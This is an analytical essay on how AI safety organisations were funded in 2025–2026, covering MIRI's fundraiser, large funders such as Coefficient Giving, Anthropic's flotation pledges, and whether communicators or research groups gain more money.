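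MIRI expected no net income from sales of the book, which had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned. The book may still have had a political benefit, which public communication can achieve without attracting donors. Mowshowitz credits it with persuading Greg Casar, a member of Congress, that AI could threaten human survival.

The timing of the gifts gives little reason to think that publicity was their immediate cause. MIRI received $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584, or 71% of the total, in the last week of the year, months after the book came out. Of that, $582,427 came on 31 December, when the appeal, the match and the American tax year all ended. MIRI says that many donors rallied at the end to secure the whole match. Its first count of donations, in January, was only just over $1.6 million, so the match may have influenced how much people gave as well as when.

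One appeal cannot isolate the effect of the book, because too much else had changed since 2019:

- MIRI had run no fundraiser for six years. Anyone who became interested during that time and first gave in 2025 counts as new, whether or not they had seen the book.
- The match gave people a reason to give that had nothing to do with publicity.
- The move to communications may have attracted some donors and put off others, and the figures show only the combined result.
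- Prices in cryptocurrency markets fell in late 2025. People with money in cryptocurrency have given heavily to MIRI in good years, and MIRI thinks the fall may have reduced their gifts.

"New" also means new to MIRI, so some of the 195 may have worried about AI for years and given to other groups. MIRI announced the appeal on LessWrong, an online forum where people were discussing AI risk long before the public took an interest, so it would have reached many such readers. The simplest way to learn more would be to ask each new donor when they first heard of the risk, what made them give, and where the money would have gone otherwise.

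These donors were also fairly rich. Their first gifts averaged $3,500, far more than most households could give after seeing a television interview. The appeal probably reached well-paid people who already knew something about AI, so it is weak evidence about what the wider public might do. In early 2026, two large donors gave MIRI more than seven times what all 350 had given together.

### Pooled funds and campaign groups

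A pooled fund spares donors the work of finding an organisation and deciding whether to trust it. Longview ran one for the public, the Emerging Challenges Fund, which covered engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons as well as AI. Longview Philanthropy (2025) reported in *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* that the fund had taken in $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, or about $690 each. It had six times as many donors as MIRI, but their average gift was less than a seventh the size. Longview announced these figures on 19 November, so they leave out the end of December, when MIRI received most of its money.

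It is unclear whether the fund was growing. In 2026 Longview said that "more than 2,000" people had given since the fund launched in August 2022, about the same as its figure for 2025 alone. Either nearly all of the fund's donors gave in 2025, or one of the two figures is less precise than it appears.

The fund is now closing, in a year when concern about AI matches the highest level Pew has measured. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* explains that running a public fund well takes sustained time and attention, and that Longview is better placed to advise major donors. Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025, of which the public fund accounted for at most about 3%. Two clients each giving the $1 million that Longview looks for would have brought in more than all 2,171 of the fund's donors. Small donors can still use the Risks and Resilience Fund at Giving What We Can,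 a charity that encourages people to give a share of their income, but Longview has not evaluated that fund in depth.

The closure shows that small donors can be too few to justify the staff time they take. Growing concern would help an organisation only if it also had someone to run the fund, write the reports and answer the emails.

Campaign groups should gain most directly from public worry, but they sometimes ask the public for very small sums. In December 2025 PauseAI appealed for €21,000, with donations to be matched, to pay stipends to ten volunteers during 2026. The donor list on its fundraising page had 15 entries.

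New grassroots groups are also forming. HIC (2026), which Vael Gates founded in January, wants to make AI safeguards an important issue in the 2028 election. It is looking for donations of any size and for volunteers, especially students, parents and people in smaller cities. It made this appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Sastry also wrote in 2016. PauseAI argued there too that its attempt to build a mass movement was among the best uses of money to reduce AI risk. Groups that want to mobilise the public are therefore still asking an old and fairly small community for money.

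Political giving has moved faster. On 30 June 2026 Public First Action, an advocacy group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards, said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that its organisers credited a backlash against pro-AI groups spending money to defeat such candidates. This fits McCluskey's idea that donations follow conflict better than it fits Sastry's idea that they follow explanation. But a handful of rich people could have given most of the $80 million, and the organisers had an interest in describing the donations as a popular backlash.

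The announcement also came before the Hugging Face attack in July and Coxon's resignation in September. Those events should have given campaigners their best chance yet to gain members and money. But neither PauseAI nor ControlAI, which lobbies politicians in Britain and the United States, appears to have published donor or member numbers from before and after them, so the events' effect on giving is unknown.

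### Have new converts brought large sums?

Manifund's July 2026 survey of funders found that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from people newly persuaded of the risk. It also found that the big funders had been in the field for a long time, apart from the foundation that holds a large stake in OpenAI.

This is the most direct judgement available on Sastry's second step, but the compiler admitted to knowing little about AI safety funding before starting the survey. The survey covers foundations and funds that make grants, so it would miss a thousand new donors who each gave $500 directly to an organisation. It could also miss a billionaire who became worried in 2025 and hired an adviser, because the donations would show up only as a larger total for the adviser, and Longview's clients are mostly private.

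The missing small donors hardly affect the conclusion about money, because a thousand people giving $500 each would add only half a million dollars to a field that takes in hundreds of millions. Hidden large donors matter much more, since a few of them could change the total. Their arrival would support Sastry's claim that concern enlarges the pool, but readers of public appeals would still have no more say in who gets the money.

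The survey was also taken in the month of the Hugging Face attack. New large donors usually take advice, set up a legal structure and start with small grants, so little money from people persuaded by that summer's events would have appeared by then.

### Do appeals create giving or move it?

A gift from a new donor may add nothing to the field's income, because the donor may have redirected it from another AI safety group. Economists call an increase in total giving "lift" and a change in which charity receives the money or when it is given "shift".

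In *Lift and Shift* (2022), Kimberley Scharf, Sarah Smith and Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm studied how British donors responded to major disaster relief appeals. The appeals raised total giving without reducing donations to other charities overall, although the timing of some of those donations changed. If AI safety donors behaved the same way, organisations would have little reason to fear each other's fundraising.

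There are reasons to doubt that rising public concern brings in new donors. A disaster appeal asks a very wide public for help with something visible and urgent, and many people respond with money they had not planned to give to anyone. AI safety groups draw heavily on people who plan their giving. Someone who has promised 10% of their income to charity and already gives that much can give to MIRI only by giving less to something else. The field still gains if the money would have gone to a global health charity, for example, but not if it would have gone to another AI safety group. Donors like these probably move more money away from other recipients than donors to the British disaster appeals did, though nobody seems to have measured this.

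Donations can rise sharply when a cause suddenly gains public attention, as happened to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). In January 2017 President Trump barred travellers from several mostly Muslim countries, and the ACLU immediately challenged the order in court. In one weekend it received about $24 million online from some 356,000 people, about six times what it usually raised online in a year. The average gift was under $70. The surge lasted for some time, with membership growing from about 400,000 before the 2016 election to about 1.8 million by 2018.

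The ACLU's donors already knew its name, could see the harm on television, and knew which court case their money would support, so all they had left to do was donate. An AI safety organisation that wanted the same result after an incident like the Hugging Face attack would need to be famous beforehand and have something specific to do about it that week. Lawsuits come closest to that kind of immediate, specific response. Mowshowitz reports that a small group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has sued OpenAI over the attack. The group can tell donors exactly what their money is for. A research institute may respond to the same incident with a paper that appears a year later.

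During a surge, this gives communicators and litigators an advantage that a research organisation would not gain from clearer writing alone. Until January 2027, when organisations can count what they received in the last week of December, it will be hard to tell whether the summer of 2026 produced a surge.

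## Where has most of the new money come from?

According to the available figures, more than half of the growth in AI safety funding has come from funders founded in 2019 or earlier. People who became rich from AI companies have pledged far more money to charity, but they have promised very little of that money to AI safety, and they cannot give most of it before 2027.

### The main funders

Manifund compiled the figures below from funders' announcements, grant lists and job advertisements, along with some private information, and last updated them on 1 November 2026. Several of the 2026 figures are targets or estimates.

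| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Staff member's post; covers all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target in hiring materials that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit; includes other causes |
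| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | Target in a job advertisement; over $60 million by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants to 1 November, projected to the full year |
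| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | 10 | A pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donations to 1 November, projected to the full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Money its predecessor had left when it closed |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

Coefficient accounts for 72% of the listed total in 2025 and 54% in 2026. Its share falls even though its own giving more than doubles, because the other funders' combined giving grows from $157 million to $852 million.

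Both percentages could be quite inaccurate. By the autumn, Coefficient's public lists showed $287 million of relevant grants for 2026, and Manifund knew of three unlisted grants worth at least $240 million. If this $527 million were all that Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2026, its share would be 38%. The rest of the $1 billion may include AI grants that Coefficient has yet to publish, but some of it will go to other dangers, such as engineered pathogens. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess, and without it Coefficient's share would be 62%, counting the full $1 billion.

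The gaps and double counting matter less. Astralis and the GTR fund's parent foundation both made grants before 2026, so the 2025 total is too low and Coefficient's 72% share is a little too high. Double counting inflates the total and so understates Coefficient's share.

The table also leaves out governments. Canada and Germany are giving C$300 million to LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 to build safer AI systems, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. That is roughly the total Longview hoped to direct to AI safety grants in 2026.

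### Long-standing donors

Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic provide $690 million of the $1.29 billion increase in the table, or 54%. That share depends heavily on Coefficient reaching $1 billion. If it stopped at $527 million, the three would provide only 27% of a smaller increase, and most of the rest would come from the OpenAI Foundation and funds that serve large donors.

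The Survival and Flourishing Fund's growth also comes from a long-standing donor, Moskovitz. In the fund's main 2026 round, Tallinn is paying $34.1 million, almost the same amount as the fund recommended in all of 2025, and Moskovitz is paying another $29 million. Moskovitz has also promised about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Unless these sums are already part of Coefficient's $1 billion, the field looks slightly more concentrated when counted by donor than Coefficient's share suggests.

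The growth in donations has come mainly through funders who can question an organisation in private. The public appeals with published results raised a few million dollars at most. This counts against Sastry's argument that the readers of public explanations would matter more as donations grew.

Small donors may still matter where large ones cannot give. *Open Thread 451*, a September 2026 post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, said that billionaires had covered most of the obvious causes in AI safety. But some partisan organisations, and especially candidates for office, cannot accept certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors, according to the post. On that view, growing public concern would help political campaigns financially much more than it would help research institutes.

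### Newly persuaded donors

The clearest public example of a rich newcomer is Jan Beckers, a German technology investor. On 14 September 2026 he committed €50 million to the GTR AI Safety Fund over three to seven years, or between €7 million and €17 million a year. The events of summer 2026 may have increased his giving, but he and his sister Lisa had set up the foundation behind the fund in 2023, and it had already supported groups such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

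Beckers made a large public commitment about three years after setting up a foundation. If other donors take as long, those who became worried in 2026 will add little to the totals until near the end of the decade.

Other newcomers may be giving through Astralis, Longview or the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund that a former BlackRock portfolio manager founded in 2023. None of the three publishes a full donor list. Even if newcomers supplied all the money that these three and the GTR fund expect to move in 2026, they would account for 19% of the listed total. The true share is probably much lower, because Longview has advised rich donors since 2018.

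Some announced money never arrives. The Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund concluded that this seems not to have happened, and the fund's website no longer makes the claim.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of OpenAI. That stake is worth about $220 billion, according to Forbes Croatia's *AI boom je stvorio novu generaciju mladih filantropa*, an article on young donors who made their money in AI. In principle, the foundation could pay for everything in the funder table for a century.

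The foundation has given little to AI safety so far, and its giving is hard to trace. Its AI resilience programme covers the safety of AI models, but also biological threats, cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants from this programme, but by November it had not published a list of recipients. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for the year also looks high, given that the magazine *Inside Philanthropy* reported that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes by late September.

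Outside groups cannot apply for the foundation's AI safety money. It has named only three people who work on AI resilience, although it is hiring more.

### Anthropic's flotation and the pledges

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. It priced them at $83 on 18 November, and trading began the next day. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $87.64 by the close on 23 November.

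The company, its staff and its seven founders have all promised shares to good causes. At the $83 price, these promises are worth about $248 billion:

| Promise | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has already contributed the shares | No timetable |
| Employees' pledges and Anthropic's match | $66 billion (estimate) | Employees still have to make the gifts | Mostly from spring 2027 |
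| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Founders can withdraw it | Mostly during 2027 |

The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of Anthropic. Anthropic's board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so it decides what the fund pays for. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests large donations to established nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people, and gives AI's effects on jobs as an example of a problem to address. It also lists safety research among the work that Anthropic keeps in-house, because such research also has commercial value. AI safety groups outside Anthropic therefore have little reason to count on the fund.

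About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme that lets them pledge shares to charity. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. If an early employee pledges 1,000 shares, the combined gift is worth $332,000 at $83 a share. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises a TechCrunch investigation.

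The rules on selling shares delay these gifts. According to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results. After that, most of them must fix the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must then wait at least 60 days before selling. Under the prospectus, shares become available for sale in stages, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. The largest release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes just after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or on 17 May if that is earlier. Many employees also cannot give away most of their shares before the spring.

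Even then, the money may take years to reach a working charity. Many employees are likely to use donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a sponsoring charity that give the donor an immediate tax deduction and let them recommend grants later. US law doesn't require each account to pay out a minimum amount every year. An employee can therefore complete the gift in 2027 and get the company's match, but not recommend a grant to an AI safety organisation until 2035.

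The pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their shares is the largest promise and the least certain. The company's prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to Canelakes, and the founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients. Restrictions on selling their shares last up to a year after the flotation, although they can sell some after about six months.

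### How much of this money is for AI safety?

Anthropic has announced $440 million of specific commitments. Only $40 million of that is for outside work on AI safeguards, and it went to the advocacy group Public First Action. The other $400 million consists of $200 million for research and other work on AI and jobs, $150 million to place early-career workers at nonprofits where they help with AI, and $50 million for nonprofits around San Francisco.

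TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that much of the money from the flotation would go to AI safety research and groups connected with effective altruism. That is plausible, because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over worries about safety, and effective altruism shaped the company's early culture. But the interviews only record expectations, and nobody has published a total for employee pledges that name an AI safety organisation.

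Even a small share of this money would greatly increase the field's income. If 1% of the $248 billion went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive $248 million a year, about as much as Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. At 5%, it would be $1.24 billion a year. Both percentages are invented, but the field's income depends heavily on the choices of a few founders and some thousands of employees.

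Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that this is a modelled projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. The figure also covers all causes, not just AI safety. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so Berger's figure would be an increase of about 6%. AI safety would need nearly 5% of the new money to double the listed total for 2026.

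Other estimates are close to Berger's. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the addition at $37 billion a year or more, and Jamie Hackleman of JPMorgan's private bank estimated it at about $30 billion. All three estimates depend on share prices and on rich people giving what they say they will. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. But he thinks AI donors may act faster than earlier generations because they see the technology as both very promising and very dangerous.

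### Other causes want the same donors

In late 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose show is popular in the AI industry, interviewed Lewis Bollard, who runs Coefficient's farm animal programme. Patel offered $250,000 of his own money to match listeners' donations to FarmKind, which raises money to fight factory farming. Bollard feared the appeal would fail, so he quietly asked some existing donors to be ready to give. Listeners gave the full $250,000 in less than two days. Patel and Bollard hurried to find more donors to match further gifts, and the appeal raised nearly $2.5 million.

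Bollard estimates that 80–90% of the donors had never supported work against factory farming before, and that most of them worked for AI companies. These figures, reported by Forbes Croatia, are his own impressions. MIRI, which warned people about the technology these donors build and had just published a bestseller, raised $1.8 million before its match in the same period. FarmKind's total was much larger, but it appears to include matching money, so the gap is smaller than it seems.

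The farm animal appeal fits Sastry's view of donors better than most of the evidence from AI safety does. Patel made one claim, that a dollar could keep ten hens out of cages for a year, which his listeners could understand without knowing anything about animal charities. An AI safety organisation can rarely offer such a figure, because nobody knows how much a research paper lowers the chance of a disaster.

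After the public appeal, Bollard and Patel began hosting private, informal dinners at AI companies, including OpenAI. Bollard says he raised $40 million for farm animals in 2026. Groups that work on wild animals and global poverty are preparing for the same donors. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months working out how to expand quickly and has arranged a supply of cheap mobile phones so that more people can receive its payments.

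Much of this contest takes place out of public view. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, has met a couple of Anthropic employees but thinks his contacts with their philanthropic advisers may matter more. He expects many people to ask new billionaires for money, and he has tried to approach these donors slowly. If advisers decide which organisations the donors hear about, a clear website will help mainly by persuading the advisers.

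Donors from AI companies can support several causes. Hackleman lists AI safety among the popular ones, along with protection against biological threats, nuclear weapons policy and medical research. Founders Pledge asks start-up founders to promise part of their future wealth to charity. Its pledges rose from $1.2 billion in 2025 to more than $4 billion in the first half of 2026, and AI founders account for over a third of all the money its members have promised. AI safety could receive much more than before even if its share of donations fell.

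### Can AI wealth pay for scrutiny of AI companies?

An organisation that investigates AI companies has to be willing to publish findings that could lower their share prices, so its independence is open to question if its donors own those shares. A scandal that made AI companies less valuable would also leave these donors with less to give just when more investigation was needed.

Stan makes this objection using the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. It runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, whose money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, so a suspicious reader might expect the donors to favour harsh findings about OpenAI, and mild ones about Anthropic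 if Redwood investigated it. Stan's article does not show that Coefficient influenced the findings in either direction.

In 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit so that they would not profit from them, according to KSL. But they have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check what it will spend the money on.

Coefficient adopted a broader policy in October 2026. By default, it and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, donate all the shares they get from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) confirms the arrangement. Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, so the gifts could be large. Under the policy, Coefficient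 does not gain financially when it funds a campaign for rules that would help one of these companies. The policy does less to prevent bias from loyalty, since Coefficient may still want a company it chose to back to succeed.

Astralis avoids more of the problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. Its growth to more than $60 million by August 2026 suggests that a fund can expand without such money. But its target for the year is only about 5% of the listed total, and Manifund's description of the rule does not mention outside investors in AI companies. If every AI safety funder adopted the rule, the field would give up its best chance of large new donations.

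Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action show that an AI company will sometimes fund a campaign to regulate its own industry. The company gave $20 million in February 2026 and later another $20 million, on condition that the group did not use the money to help or oppose any candidate, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. The first gift was about a quarter of the $80 million the group reported raising by 30 June, which makes that total weaker evidence of a popular backlash. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to a linked super PAC, a committee that can spend without limit on elections, and Anthropic employees gave $2.15 million in one quarter.

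These gifts are weak evidence that AI money can support independent scrutiny. Anthropic was paying to support stronger safety rules, which it already wanted and some of its competitors opposed. Rules that apply to every company could also hurt Anthropic less than its rivals if it already meets them. A large gift from Anthropic or its staff to a group that investigates Anthropic or campaigns to stop its next model would be stronger evidence.

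Gifts from individual Anthropic employees may raise fewer concerns than gifts from the company. Once an employee has put shares into a donor-advised fund, the fund can sell them, and a later fall in Anthropic's share price no longer affects that money. But the employee still recommends the grants and may still work for the company or own more of its shares. An organisation that hopes for such grants may also soften its criticism of the company without anyone asking it to, and outsiders would find that very hard to detect.

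Selling quickly would also protect the field against a crash. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes also depend heavily on AI, so long-standing donors might have to cut back at the same time as newly rich ones. Another person thought this might not matter much, because donations would be less useful if AI had slowed down.

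At the price on 23 November, the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and Anthropic's match were together worth about $144 billion. An 80% fall would leave about $29 billion, still about 15 times the listed total for AI safety in 2026. Such a fall would be more dangerous for an organisation that hires in 2027 expecting gifts from Anthropic's staff, because donors who have just lost most of their wealth may decide to keep the rest.

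## Have communicators outcompeted research organisations for money?

The largest AI safety grants announced in 2026 went to research organisations, and I have found no research organisation that lost its income to a communicator.

Communicators also have more money than they did in 2016, although some still appeal for sums that a large research institute spends in a day. The 2016 warning could be right in a narrower sense, because an organisation's income can rise even as its share of total funding falls or it changes its work to keep donors.

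### A model of the contest for donations

Suppose several organisations compete for a fixed pool of donations, V. Each decides how much to spend on fundraising, and donors divide the pool in proportion to that spending. An organisation that spends x while its rivals spend y in total receives Vx/(x + y). After paying for its fundraising, it has Vx/(x + y) − x left for its work.

A group raises its fundraising spending until one more dollar spent brings in one more dollar of donations. The extra income from that dollar is Vy/(x + y)². If there are n identical groups, each group's rivals together spend y = (n − 1)x, so the condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1. Each group therefore spends V(n − 1)/n².

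With five groups competing for a pool of $10 million, each spends $1.6 million on fundraising. That totals $8 million and leaves $2 million for the work, or $400,000 per group. If they all agreed to stop fundraising, each would still receive $2 million and could spend all of it on the work. But any one of them could then take the whole pool with a small campaign, so the agreement would be hard to keep.

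Fundraising may also enlarge the pool of donations. If each dollar spent adds 50 cents to the pool, each group gets back half of what it spends. Fundraising then costs each group half as much, so it spends twice as much, $3.2 million. The five groups now spend $16 million and the pool grows to $18 million, but the amount left is still $2 million because the extra fundraising uses up all the extra donations.

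The model assumes that the groups are identical, care only about the money left over, and have the cash to spend in advance. It also assumes that donors respond to fundraising and ignore the quality of the work. Most importantly, it assigns no value to explanation itself, which is false for communicators because explanation is their product. One television interview can both warn the public and bring in donations.

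Suppose we change the model so that a research organisation competes with a communicator for $10 million, and half of what the communicator spends on fundraising pays for publicity it wanted anyway. The research organisation then spends $2.2 million and receives a third of the pool, while the communicator spends $4.4 million and receives two-thirds. Two research organisations would have received $5 million each. The communicator receives more, even if its explanations are no better, because fundraising effectively costs it less.

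If the pool then doubles to $20 million, the research organisation receives $6.7 million. Its share is smaller than it would have been against another research organisation, but it receives more than the $5 million it would have got from half of the original pool.

This is a reasonable description of how people respond to public appeals, but it fits foundations badly because their staff can ask about the work itself. A research organisation that persuades one foundation in a few meetings can avoid most of the competition.

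### Recent grants and budgets

Coefficient Giving has increased its grants faster than small donations could plausibly have grown. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building. The total for 2026 was on course to pass $1 billion. In August alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

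The post gives a separate figure for protection against biological threats, so the $1 billion appears to be for AI work alone. In Manifund's survey, the $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks. If the post's wording is right, AI safety's income in 2026 is higher than that survey suggests. However, the $1 billion consists of commitments, some of which will pay for several years of work.

The largest grant went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that researches alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it will receive $108 million, plus another $52 million if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. Coefficient is initially its only funder. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation.

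Stan's article put Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research at $36 million, but Coefficient Giving says its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years. The funder's figure is the better one to use. The smaller figure may cover a single year, since half of $70 million is $35 million.

FAR.AI, which studies how AI systems fail and how to make them more reliable, has a wider set of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a research centre at Georgetown University and an industry-backed safety fund. All are institutions that can examine a proposal before funding it.

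The table lists these grants alongside the most recent figures for several communicators. The amounts cover different periods and kinds of money, so they indicate scale but cannot be ranked exactly.

| Organisation | Main product | Amount | What the amount covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Research | $160 million | One grant, including $52 million with conditions | July 2026 |
| Redwood Research | Research | Over $70 million | Recommended funding for two years | September 2026 |
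| Epoch AI | Research and data on AI progress | $68 million | Recommended funding for three years | September 2026 |
| FAR.AI | Research | Over $30 million | Commitments from several funders | During 2025 |
| MIRI | Communication and policy research | $8 million | Median forecast of 2026 spending | December 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | Advocacy and grantmaking | $7.08 million | Grants it made to others, excluding its own costs | 2025 |
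| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | Research, communication and advocacy | $1.06 million | Survival and Flourishing Fund recommendations only | 2025 |
| PauseAI | Campaigning | €21,000 | Target of one appeal, before matching | December 2025 |

Redwood's grant is about $35 million a year, more than four times MIRI's planned spending. One day of that funding is more than PauseAI sought for a year of stipends.

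The table lacks comparable totals for METR, Apollo Research and ControlAI. It also understates the funding of the Future of Life Institute, which received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, in 2021. A communicator thus received a larger gift than any research organisation in the table. But a gift from one very rich donor is poor evidence that clear public explanations attract many small donors.

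### Have research organisations lost income or share?

The research organisations in the table are growing. FAR.AI planned to go from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. Epoch's new three-year funding from Coefficient is more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years, so its yearly support will be at least 2.7 times as high. These figures are evidence against the idea that research organisations have lost income outright.

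However, successful organisations are more likely to announce their funding, and a small research group could close without many people noticing. Some individual researchers and young projects did lose a source of money. Manifund reports that the Long-Term Future Fund, which backed many of them, gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. The number of grants fell from 100–200 a year to 20. The fund closed in August 2026, and its outgoing managers said part of the reason was institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. Manifund does not mention competition from communicators.

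MIRI's finances are the most direct test of Sastry's warning. Its 2016 budget was about $1.75 million, roughly a fifth of the field's estimated spending in 2017. Its planned spending for 2026 is more than four times as high, but that is well under 1% of what Manifund expects funders to give that year.

Most of that share went to organisations with private access to large funders, and many of these organisations do research. This fits Sastry's wording, which covered research groups as well as campaigners. It fits his mechanism less well, because Resolution and Redwood did not win their grants by persuading thousands of people who read about them online.

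Communicators have probably gained some share too. The field had few campaign groups in 2016, but by mid-2026 Public First Action alone had raised more than $80 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, describe political committees that favour AI safety as a major funding force in the midterm elections. Whether research has lost much share depends heavily on whether election money is counted, and donors who want to elect a candidate may never have considered funding a research institute.

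The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants could show how one funder divides its money, but its categories do not separate research from communication. In 2025 it recommended 88 grants worth $34.3 million. In its main 2026 round it recommended 115 grants worth $63.1 million, divided as follows:

| Part of the 2026 round | Amount recommended |
|---|---|
| Freedom track | $31.22 million |
| Main track | $13.49 million |
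| Fairness track | $8.02 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $10.40 million |

The fund had expected the Freedom track to distribute only $2–4 million. The increase does not by itself show that campaigners gained, because recipients' work cannot be inferred from the name of the track. Many recipients also do several kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety, for example, publishes research, writes a newsletter and organises public statements, so counting its grant under one heading would make the result look more precise than it is.

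Tallinn's priorities leave room for advocacy. They include liability laws, speed limits on AI development, ways to switch systems off, and constructive uses of AI. A campaign for such laws could appeal to him more directly than research on how models work internally.

The Future of Life Institute is a small example of money moving towards communication. It has paused its PhD fellowship while it reassesses the programme, and its only open programme funds people who make online content about AI safety. But it gave its largest grant in 2025, $2.3 million, to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. It also gave $1 million to HITRECORD, an online media company.

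### Why do grassroots groups say they are short of money?

The strongest complaint about funding now comes from grassroots groups, which Sastry's argument might have led people to expect to win the competition for money. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), posted on 25 November, argues that these groups have received far less than the rest of the field, both as charities and as advocacy organisations. Gates considers grassroots advocacy, and arguably communication too, the most underfunded area in AI safety given its urgency and potential.

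Gates thinks there is probably only a short period in which people can slow AI development. Building campaigns, moving donors' money and turning it into results all take time, so on this view money that arrives within weeks would be worth more than the same money months later.

Gates also argues that poorly funded organisations learn to limit their ambitions. A group that expects to run out of money may pass up an ambitious campaign it could have carried out. Funders may then see its modest results and conclude that it deserves only a modest grant. To break this cycle, funders would have to give the group money before it has the achievements that usually justify it.

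Gates, who founded the grassroots group Humans in Control, knows this work well but also has a reason to think it matters. Most of the organisations in the post described themselves, and nobody independently checked their claims. The grants in the table support the claim that campaigners receive less than researchers, but they don't show whether another dollar would do more good at a campaign group.

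Some campaigns have grown with little money. A few dozen people attended a PauseAI protest in London in summer 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. About eight months later, a march that PauseAI helped to organise with a new group, Pull the Plug, drew an estimated 300 people at its busiest point. That is still a small crowd for London, and many attended because they were worried about jobs, art or democracy, concerns that AI safety funders may not share.

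Funders are cautious about public campaigns partly because campaigns are hard to control. According to Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process, does not want to fund work that would predictably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. It also refuses to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. An alarming campaign could be turned down for inflaming debate even if a research paper with the same conclusion would be acceptable.

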